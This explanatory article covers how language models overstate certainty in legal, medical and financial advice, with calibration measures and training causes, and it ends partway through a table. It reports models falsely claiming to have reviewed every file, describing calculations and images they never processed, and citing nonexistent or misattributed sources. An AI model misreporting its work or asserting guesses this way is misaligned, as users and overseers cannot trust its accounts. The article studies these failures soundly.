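# Language models asserting unwarranted certainty in legal, medical and financial advice

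## What makes certainty in advice unwarranted

A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. People now ask chat services that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they would once have taken to a lawyer, a doctor or an accountant. They ask how long they have to appeal, whether a mole looks dangerous, or whether they can deduct an expense. The replies usually sound certain. Often that certainty is warranted, because the answer is well known or the model has a good source to work from. Sometimes the model has very little basis for its answer, but the reply sounds just as certain.

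Certainty in advice is unwarranted when the wording expresses more confidence than the evidence supports. This is a different fault from being wrong, though the two often occur together. An answer stated without qualification gives the reader no reason to check it, even when it is a guess that happens to be right. If the answer identifies its weak point, the reader can check that point and may catch an error.

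### How a chat model produces an answer

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next and adds one of the likelier ones to the text. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, says that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" and that their output is the likeliest combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer.

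Nothing in the way a language model generates text ties the tone of a sentence to a check of its content. Court forms and law-firm websites ordinarily use sentences like "You must file within 30 days." A model trained on such pages will readily write in the same style, whether the number appears often in its training text or merely fits the sentence.

Many services can also search the web and give the results to the model, which engineers call retrieval. The model usually decides whether to search, and models differ greatly in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 user questions. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The models answered the rest from what they had learned in training. Skipping the search is often reasonable, since an automated judge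 rated answers as more factually accurate when the models had chosen not to search than when they had searched. Searching also doesn't always improve accuracy. On the questions for which it searched, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.81 when search was switched off, while Claude scored slightly worse with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

Whether a language model searches the web can depend on rather superficial features of a question's wording. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested questions meant to need a search and found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98–99% of those containing a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but for only 77–82% of those without one. So a tenant who asks about "the 2026 rules" may get an answer from a current web page, while a neighbour who asks about "the rules" may get one from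 the model's memory, in the same tone. The tone is therefore no evidence of a search, and OpenAI's own help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, includes the warning "Confidence isn't reliability". Links to web pages in the reply are some evidence that the model searched.

### Truth, confidence and wording

An answer's truth, the model's internal confidence in it, and the certainty it expresses are three different things. Truth depends on the facts, such as whether a deadline is actually 30 days. Internal confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its wording. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer returns. Expressed certainty is how sure the answer sounds. A model can express certainty as a number ("I am 90% sure"), but in advice it mostly does so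 through a confident register of flat assertions, phrases like "must" and "is required", precise figures, and formal citations.

Asking a model how sure it is tells a user little about the probability it assigns to its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models answer questions with a fixed set of options and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option. At the level of individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rise and fall together. The researchers note that token probability is itself an imperfect measure of a model's confidence.

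Models can also sound just as confident when they are much less accurate. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive models' written reasoning sounds, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model got 76% of legal reasoning questions right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its decisiveness was 0.67 on the legal set and 0.68 on the hard one. The decisiveness of a larger model, QwQ-32B, fell from 0.62 to 0.55 as the questions got harder, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 11%. These scores measure the reasoning that leads up to an answer, so they are weaker evidence about the final wording that a user acts on.

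Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 60% are right, it is overconfident. Researchers have several formulas for measuring this gap, all of which require a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A calibrated model can therefore still serve a particular user badly. For example, if it is right about four deadlines in five and states all five without qualification, its internal confidence may be well calibrated, but the user who receives the wrong deadline gets no warning.

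A hedge is a word or clause that marks a particular claim as uncertain or conditional, such as "probably" or "unless a government agency is involved". A disclaimer, such as "this is not legal advice", covers the whole answer without showing which sentence to doubt. Hedges are more useful than disclaimers, but models do not use them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same uncertain phrase went with substantially different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions, so "it is likely" may reflect one level of confidence in a tax answer and another in an answer about a drug.

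A claim is warranted when the speaker has support for it from a source that exists, applies to the facts, is current and says what the speaker claims. The traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* treats truth and justification as separate conditions for knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* cites philosophers who agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about a state's filing deadline and answers "30 days" because that figure is common. If the deadline is 30 days, the claim is true but unwarranted. The user is not harmed, but the same process will give the same unhedged answer to someone in a state where the deadline is 20 days.

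Advice can also be warranted and still turn out to be false. An accountant who reads the tax authority's current guidance and reports it accurately has warrant for her advice, even if a court later decides that the guidance misread the law. Some philosophers would disagree, because they hold that only knowledge entitles a person to assert something, so no false claim could ever be proper. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the rule people actually enforce on one another does not require even truth. The looser standard seems better for judging advice, since anyone can inspect the support when the advice is given, while the truth may take years to come out. But warrant cannot replace accuracy as a measure, because well-supported advice that proves wrong still costs the client money.

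### The forms the fault takes

The plainest form of unwarranted certainty is a guess phrased as a requirement. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) imagine a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating and who asks how many days there are to file a claim. Their example of a bad answer is that tenants "generally have 30 days". There is no such general rule, because the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, what the lease provides, when the tenant gave notice and which court or agency hears the claim. If anything, "generally" makes the answer worse, because it suggests a real rule with a few exceptions.

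Advice may also refer to a check that the model never made. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. Across 20 categories, some of them medical, leading models of late 2025 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, the most common results included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get such a diagnosis, with nothing in the text to show that the photograph was missing.

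Newer models make similar claims about work they have not done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the log of what the model had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs the model had not opened every file, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs the report falsely claimed full coverage. The tasks were software and document reviews, so the rate cannot be assumed to hold for advice, but legal and tax clients would also want to rely on a model's statement that it had reviewed all their documents. Models can also describe calculations they may not have done. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it was asked for the cosine of a large number.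 Its written answer described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done one.

Fabricated citations refer to cases, statutes, studies or pages that do not exist. They became notorious through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but linked to a source page that had never existed, as the testers confirmed in an archive of old web pages. An analyst who checked only the number would have accepted the sentence without learning how far to trust the report's other claims.

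A misattributed citation points to a real source that does not support the claim. Another report in the same test gave February 2024 as the date the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon, and cited the authority's own page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented source because the link opens and the topic is right. It is also common in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker, which can count only errors that someone noticed, lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

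Sometimes the source is real and the answer reports it correctly, but the rule does not apply to the user's case. It may come from another country's law. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that chatbots' answers about the law draw heavily on American and historic material. The rule may also be out of date, as when an answer in 2026 applies the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court has overruled. Or it may have an exception that the answer leaves out.

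Finally, an answer may accept a false premise in the question. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's example, a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, though she joined the majority. Their sample of a bad answer attributes her supposed dissent to a wish to leave marriage policy to the states.

### The appeal deadline

Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example shows that an unwarranted answer can look good. A user lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, in which the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The sample answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

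The rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline, but the sentence that sets it opens with exceptions (*Rule 4. Appeal as of Right*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 2026). One of them, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives every party 60 days if any party is the United States or a federal agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the user has until 30 June, a month longer than the answer allows.

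Taranukhin and Shwartz set five conditions for warrant. The source must exist, support the claim, apply in the user's legal situation, be current on the date of the question, and have the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent or an agency's list of frequently asked questions does not pass for binding law. They apply the test only to consequential claims, meaning those whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does. Their comparison case is a user who lost to a private company and gets nearly the same answer, with the same 30 days and the same rule behind it:

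| Condition | Opponent is a federal agency | Opponent is a private company |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes | Yes |
| It is current | Yes | Yes |
| It has the status that the answer gives it | Yes | Yes |
| It applies to the user's situation | No | Yes |
| It supports the claim | Only for ordinary civil cases | Yes |

Both answers begin with an unqualified yes, give a 30-day deadline and cite the same rule. A checker who asked only whether the rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines would pass both. A reader who saw the answers without the questions could hardly tell which one was wrong.

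The harm depends on the direction of the mistake. A user who believes the limit is 30 days and files within it loses only some preparation time, but one who first asks on day 40 may give up an appeal that is still open. The opposite error, believing the limit is 60 days in a case between private parties, would be worse still. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* describes these periods as jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a late appeal, apart from the limited extensions and reopenings the rule provides.

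A warranted answer can be direct. Taranukhin and Shwartz's model answer gives the ordinary 30-day limit, adds that the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, notes that this department is one, and tells the user to confirm who the parties are and compute the exact date. Adding the condition takes very few words, and the U.S. Congress fit both the rule and its exception into one clause of the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011*. By this standard, a blanket disclaimer does not fix overconfidence. Taranukhin and Shwartz also wrote a refusal that declines to give legal advice and sends the user to a lawyer. Nothing in it is false, but they fail it because it could have given the 60-day rule.

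The housing deadline is a different sort of failure. The appellant had supplied the deciding fact by naming the opponent, but the tenant had not said where the flat was, so no source could have supported any particular deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can lack warrant. They call this one "epistemic overreach", which means giving confident advice when authority is missing or in conflict, or when the facts are unknown. The other seven include non-existent sources, misattribution, the wrong jurisdiction and outdated law. Because overreach concerns the decision to give a confident answer at all, they score it by what the system should have done instead, which might be to narrow the claim, ask for a fact, warn the user, correct a premise or abstain. Here it should have asked the tenant where the flat was.

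Demir's experiment shows something close to overreach in real models. It uses a multiple-choice test built from US court opinions, in which the model picks the legal holding for which a court cited an earlier case. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and included "none of these" as an option in every question. On the altered questions, six chat models still picked a holding between 38% and 86% of the time. The models ran at low reasoning settings and replied with only a letter, so the result shows that they commit to answers without support, but not how confident a full written answer would have sounded.

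The framework has had only a small trial. Taranukhin and Shwartz took six questions and wrote three answers to each by hand: one applying the default rule, one refusing, and one keeping to what the authorities support. They drew 42 pairs of a claim and a source from the 18 answers. No answer named an invented source, yet all the default-rule answers except the one about the private company failed the test of warrant. They had designed the questions to produce that split, so the pilot shows that people can apply the labels, and that the labels distinguish between answers that would all pass simpler checks. It does not estimate how often any model fails. They also labelled the answers themselves, and they call for a larger trial on the output of real systems, with two people labelling each answer. They concede that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the verdict in that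 trial.

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the framework for law, but it also applies to medicine and finance. The missing scan fails the condition that the evidence exists, and the page on the Amazon investigation fails the condition that the source supports the claim. The status of a source is harder to judge outside law. A court system ranks its authorities formally, but a clinical guideline, a large trial and a specialist's opinion have no such fixed order, so two careful doctors could disagree about whether a flat "you should stop taking this" had enough support. Lawyers also disagree when the law is unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have the labels record that disagreement, and would mark an answer down for presenting a contested point as settled.

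## How expressed certainty is compared with accuracy

To measure overconfidence, researchers need a set of questions with known answers, a confidence figure for each reply, and a formula that compares confidence with accuracy. The formulas are simple, but choosing a confidence figure is harder because the four main ways of getting one can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers can use a stated percentage, token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a score for how assertive the wording is.

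### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

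Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about filing deadlines, giving 90% confidence for half of its answers and 60% for the rest:

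| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Brier score | Brier score if confidence had matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.2475 |

Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 12.5 points, which papers usually write as 0.125. In the first group, each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the Brier score, and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.25. With a stated confidence of 70%, the average would have been 0.21. A stated confidence of 50% on every answer would also score 0.25, so by this measure the overstatement cancelled the whole benefit of being right 70% of the time.

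Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 80 right. It is overconfident by 20 points on the first set and underconfident by 20 on the second, so its ECE is 20 points even though its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Researchers therefore often report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

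Even with a low ECE, a model's confidence figures can also be useless to the person asking. The model in the table is right 62.5% of the time. If it gave 62.5% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which deadlines to check. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore treats ranking right answers above wrong ones as a separate requirement. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

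### Asking for a percentage

The most direct method is to ask the model for the probability that each of its answers is correct, then compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. This works with any chat service and costs almost nothing. But the model produces these numbers in the same way as the rest of its text, and Wang and Zhang caution that they may reflect a learned style of communication more than real uncertainty.

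A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were in the answer. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models stated 18 points more confidence when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

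Some of the overconfidence in a stated percentage also comes from asking about only one answer. Wang and Zhang tested four models on three sets of questions that had no answer options. When the models reasoned, answered and then gave a percentage, the average ECE was 23.5 points. It fell to 14.1 when the models had to list several candidate answers, including "none of the above", and give probabilities that summed to 100%. Averaging over five repetitions reduced it to 8.6.

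A model's stated percentages can be far too high and still show which forecasts are more likely to be right. In a test of predictions about future events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time.

### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of the confidence that models state as percentages. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

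That 9-point gap combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, but it got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 83%, and it got 99% right. Psychologists have documented this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people since the 1970s. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence on easy ones.

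Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only in difficulty, because puzzles and reading passages differ in other ways too. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables give the real probability. The models' estimates averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

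The likely explanation for the hard-easy effect is statistical. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder and rise more slowly as they get easier. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case. Its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew almost point for point as questions got harder. For models trained to reason at length before answering, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Memory may explain some of this difference, since an automated judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn on the actuarial tables in about 71% of their answers. The hard-easy effect persisted in the answers without such signs.

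Newer models are still worst calibrated on hard questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on two sets of factual questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All five had their largest expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence on the exam, where they answered 5% to 21% of questions correctly and had ECEs of 0.46 to 0.81. The researchers counted a missing confidence percentage as 100%, which may have inflated some of the ECEs.

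A model's calibration figure depends heavily on the test. A developer could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by changing the mix of questions. Good average calibration on routine tax questions would be weak evidence of good calibration on the unusual cases that people take to an accountant.

### Token probabilities

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, without asking it for a number. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, they can read the probability it assigned to each letter just before writing one. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability it assigns to the word "true".

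Measuring a model's confidence by its token probabilities requires access that many commercial services don't give. Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, and no usable probabilities for o3. The method also works badly when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, and its probability mostly measures how well the answer matches the previous sentence.

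Free text causes a different problem, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The answer's probability is split among "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month from the judgment", so any one of them may have a low probability simply because there are several ways to say the same thing.

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities are better calibrated than stated percentages. Michael and colleagues found stated percentages slightly better for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the token probability P(True) better in all six of their chat models. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also judged stated confidence less reliable. Differences in test design may explain part of the disagreement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, so three-quarters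 of the ratings were for wrong answers. A model that gives every option a high percentage would do very badly on that test, but much less badly if it rated only the answers it had chosen.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. Another model groups the replies by meaning, and the share of replies in the largest group is the confidence figure. If 40 of 50 replies give a 30-day deadline, the figure is 0.8. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many times as much computation as asking each question once.

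The grouping has to be strict about details. "You have 30 days to appeal" and "You have 60 days to appeal" differ only in the number, so software that scores general similarity may group them together. Wang and Zhang found that methods that check whether answers contradict each other ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than methods based on general similarity. They suggest this is because similar sentences can conflict on a date or a quantity.

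The size of the largest group is also biased upwards, since chance helps decide which group is largest. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by picking the most common answer from 25 replies and measuring its share in 25 others. They tested the five commercial models on three sets of questions, and the corrected measure had a lower ECE than the stated percentage in 12 of the 15 combinations, though the errors were still large, from 0.17 to 0.67.

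The more serious weakness of measuring certainty by agreement among answers is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If it has learned the ordinary 30-day limit for appeals but not the exception for federal agencies, it may give the wrong deadline 50 times out of 50. On one set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 48% of the time, but the average agreement among its answers was 0.835. The percentages it stated as its confidence were closer to its actual accuracy. Deployers who use agreement to catch doubtful answers before they reach the user, as a later section describes, will miss these repeated mistakes.

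### Scoring the wording

An assertiveness score, unlike these methods, measures how certain the text that the user reads sounds. It rates a passage on a numerical scale, often from 0 for very tentative to 1 for completely certain.

The simplest way to score expressed certainty is to use a table that assigns a number to each phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled one from psychological studies in which people had put numbers on 115 expressions. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions in their answers and converted the expressions into numbers. In seven of eight tests, the numbers predicted which answers were right better than chance, but GPT-4o's did worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers attribute this to models attaching different levels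 of confidence to these words than people do. A table also can't score a flat assertion such as "You must file within 30 days", because it contains no expression of certainty to look up.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score whole passages for assertiveness. Fourteen people rated 800 texts, including newspaper comments, online arguments and writing by models. The researchers trained several models to predict the ratings. The best, a version of GPT-4o, had less than half the squared error of earlier scorers. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to assess whether fact-checked political statements were true, and to give an explanation and a level of certainty for each assessment. The correlation between that certainty and the assertiveness of the explanation was only 0.3.

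To check the scorer, the researchers asked 467 people in the United States to rate four explanations each. The scorer's figures had a correlation of about 0.6 with the human ratings, but only about 0.06 with the model's certainty. The second correlation is low partly because the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation to sound more assertive and less assertive, so most of the texts varied in tone for reasons unrelated to the model's certainty. The correlation of 0.3 for the original explanations is fairer evidence. However, among the explanations written to be least assertive, the scorer's figures had almost no relation to the human ratings (0.05).

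Ghafouri and colleagues measured "internal certainty" with a score that the model stated, which they then rescaled. They therefore compared two forms of expressed certainty, a number and a passage of prose, and found only a loose connection between them.

Gani and colleagues, whose decisiveness scores appeared in the previous section, compared how certain a model sounds with estimates of its internal confidence. They split each model's written reasoning into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step sounded. On short texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. They estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways: from token probabilities, from a measure that also uses the model's internal activity, and from the share of ten new continuations that were consistent with the step. A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between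 its decisiveness and the model's confidence. For example, a step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.4 scores 0.5.

The researchers tested seven openly available models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning problems. For the two models they studied most closely, average faithfulness was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the confidence measure. Faithfulness could be fairly high even if decisiveness did not track confidence, because the averages of both lay between about 0.54 and 0.91 on each set of problems. Across whole answers, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-based confidence measure but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations, so whether the wording appears to follow internal confidence depends on which measure is used.

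The study also shows that a model can sound hesitant without being less confident internally. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained further on long written solutions to mathematics and science problems. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The new version questioned and corrected itself more often, and its wording became less faithful to its internal confidence. Less faithful wording is not necessarily worse for a reader, because when a model is overconfident internally, its wording cannot match both its confidence and its accuracy. The two main models got fewer than half of these questions right, so if this smaller model did no better, its hesitant tone may have been closer to its actual accuracy than its internal confidence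 was.

### Calibrated numbers and uncalibrated prose

A model can therefore give well-calibrated percentages and still write overconfident advice. For the model with the 200 deadlines, an engineer could bring the ECE on those answers to zero by relabelling 90% as 70% and 60% as 55%, but the wording of the replies would not change. If every reply read "You have 30 days" and readers took that to mean 95% certainty, the prose would still be overconfident by 32.5 percentage points.

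*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out that the standard formulas for correcting a model's confidence to match its accuracy work on numbers and provide no way to express the correction in words. Studies of stated confidence can also leave out uncertainty expressed in words. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which models used phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score such replies.

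Models contain some of the information needed to word their certainty more accurately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated percentages, though the two were almost equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models contain the information needed for an honest statement of confidence but don't use it when writing. Both results concern stated confidence, and it is harder to get that information into ordinary sentences.

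Models do not distinguish well between hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* allowed for each model having its own meaning for "probably" or "perhaps". For each phrase, it measured how much a model's repeated answers agreed on average, then checked whether the phrases kept the same order from one set of questions to another. When the absence of any hedge was counted as one of the phrases, the rank correlation was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. For models like these, a reader can learn something about the model's confidence from whether an answer contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it contains.

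### From multiple choice to advice

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice tests. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) explains that these tests are useful because each question has an undisputed right answer and confidence has a clear meaning, the probability of the chosen option. For open answers, researchers use text-matching scores or another model as judge. These methods often disagree, and switching between them can reverse a study's conclusion.

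The options also help the model because they show which answers are possible, almost always include the right one, and let it compare alternatives. Wang and Zhang found better calibration when models had to consider several candidate answers, and a multiple-choice question supplies them. Someone who asks a chat service how long they have to appeal gives it no such list. A model that is well calibrated when it chooses between 14, 30, 60 and 90 days may be much less so when it has to produce the number itself.

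Tests with open questions are closer to real use, but most of them still ask for one short fact. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses mathematics problems and trivia to test a general theory that includes multiple choice as a special case. The factual questions that Wang and colleagues used are similar. A page of tax or medical advice may contain a dozen claims, some well supported and others guessed, and a single confidence figure for the page would not show which claims were guesses. Neither formula can score a reply that rightly asks the user for a missing fact.

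A grader who marks each claim separately still has to decide what counts as right. If a model tells a user who lost a case against a federal agency that people "generally" have 30 days to appeal, one grader may pass the claim because it states the ordinary rule, while another may fail it because this user has 60 days. In a test with many such cases, the two graders could disagree about whether the same answers show a well-calibrated model or a badly overconfident one.

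## Why training produces confident guesses

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by having it imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for the kinds of answers they want (reinforcement learning). Overconfident advice has causes in both stages. Experiments show some of these causes directly, while others are inferred from how the training works.

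### Rare facts in a familiar form

Models rarely get spelling, grammar or the layout of a legal citation wrong, because pretraining teaches patterns well and these follow rules that recur across millions of documents. A small court's filing limit or the holding of a minor case may appear in only one or two documents, and a model can't infer it from the rest of the training text. A model can therefore learn how a lawyer would state the limit without learning what it is.

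Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this observation into a theorem. They start from the idea that producing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, then sorts them by the probability that the base model gives to each. Apart from two correction terms, the researchers prove that:

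share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

One correction is small when false candidates far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. If the training text contains no clue to someone's birthday, sorting true dates from false ones will often fail, so the model will often generate a wrong date.

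For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

The researchers asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. The birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave three wrong dates in the correct format: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

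The theorem fits some legal facts better than others. It assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely to be right, but a model may do fairly well on filing limits by guessing 30 days everywhere. The theorem also subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong candidates from its minimum error rate. That is about half a percentage point for birthdays, but 50 points for a filing limit with only four plausible wrong values, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors if 20% of limits appear once in the training data. The holding of an obscure case is closer to the birthday example because it has a great many plausible wrong versions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

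Pretraining explains why a model lacks a fact, but it doesn't fully explain why the model sounds sure. A base model that lacks a fact usually spreads its probability over several candidate answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open base models on 22,267 factual questions. The models gave a wrong answer with an average token probability of 95% or more on only 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions. In principle, post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever its probability is spread over several answers.

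### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to teach this because of how developers grade models. On most tests, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

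Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This equals zero when p = t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, but its formula gives 3.)

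| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
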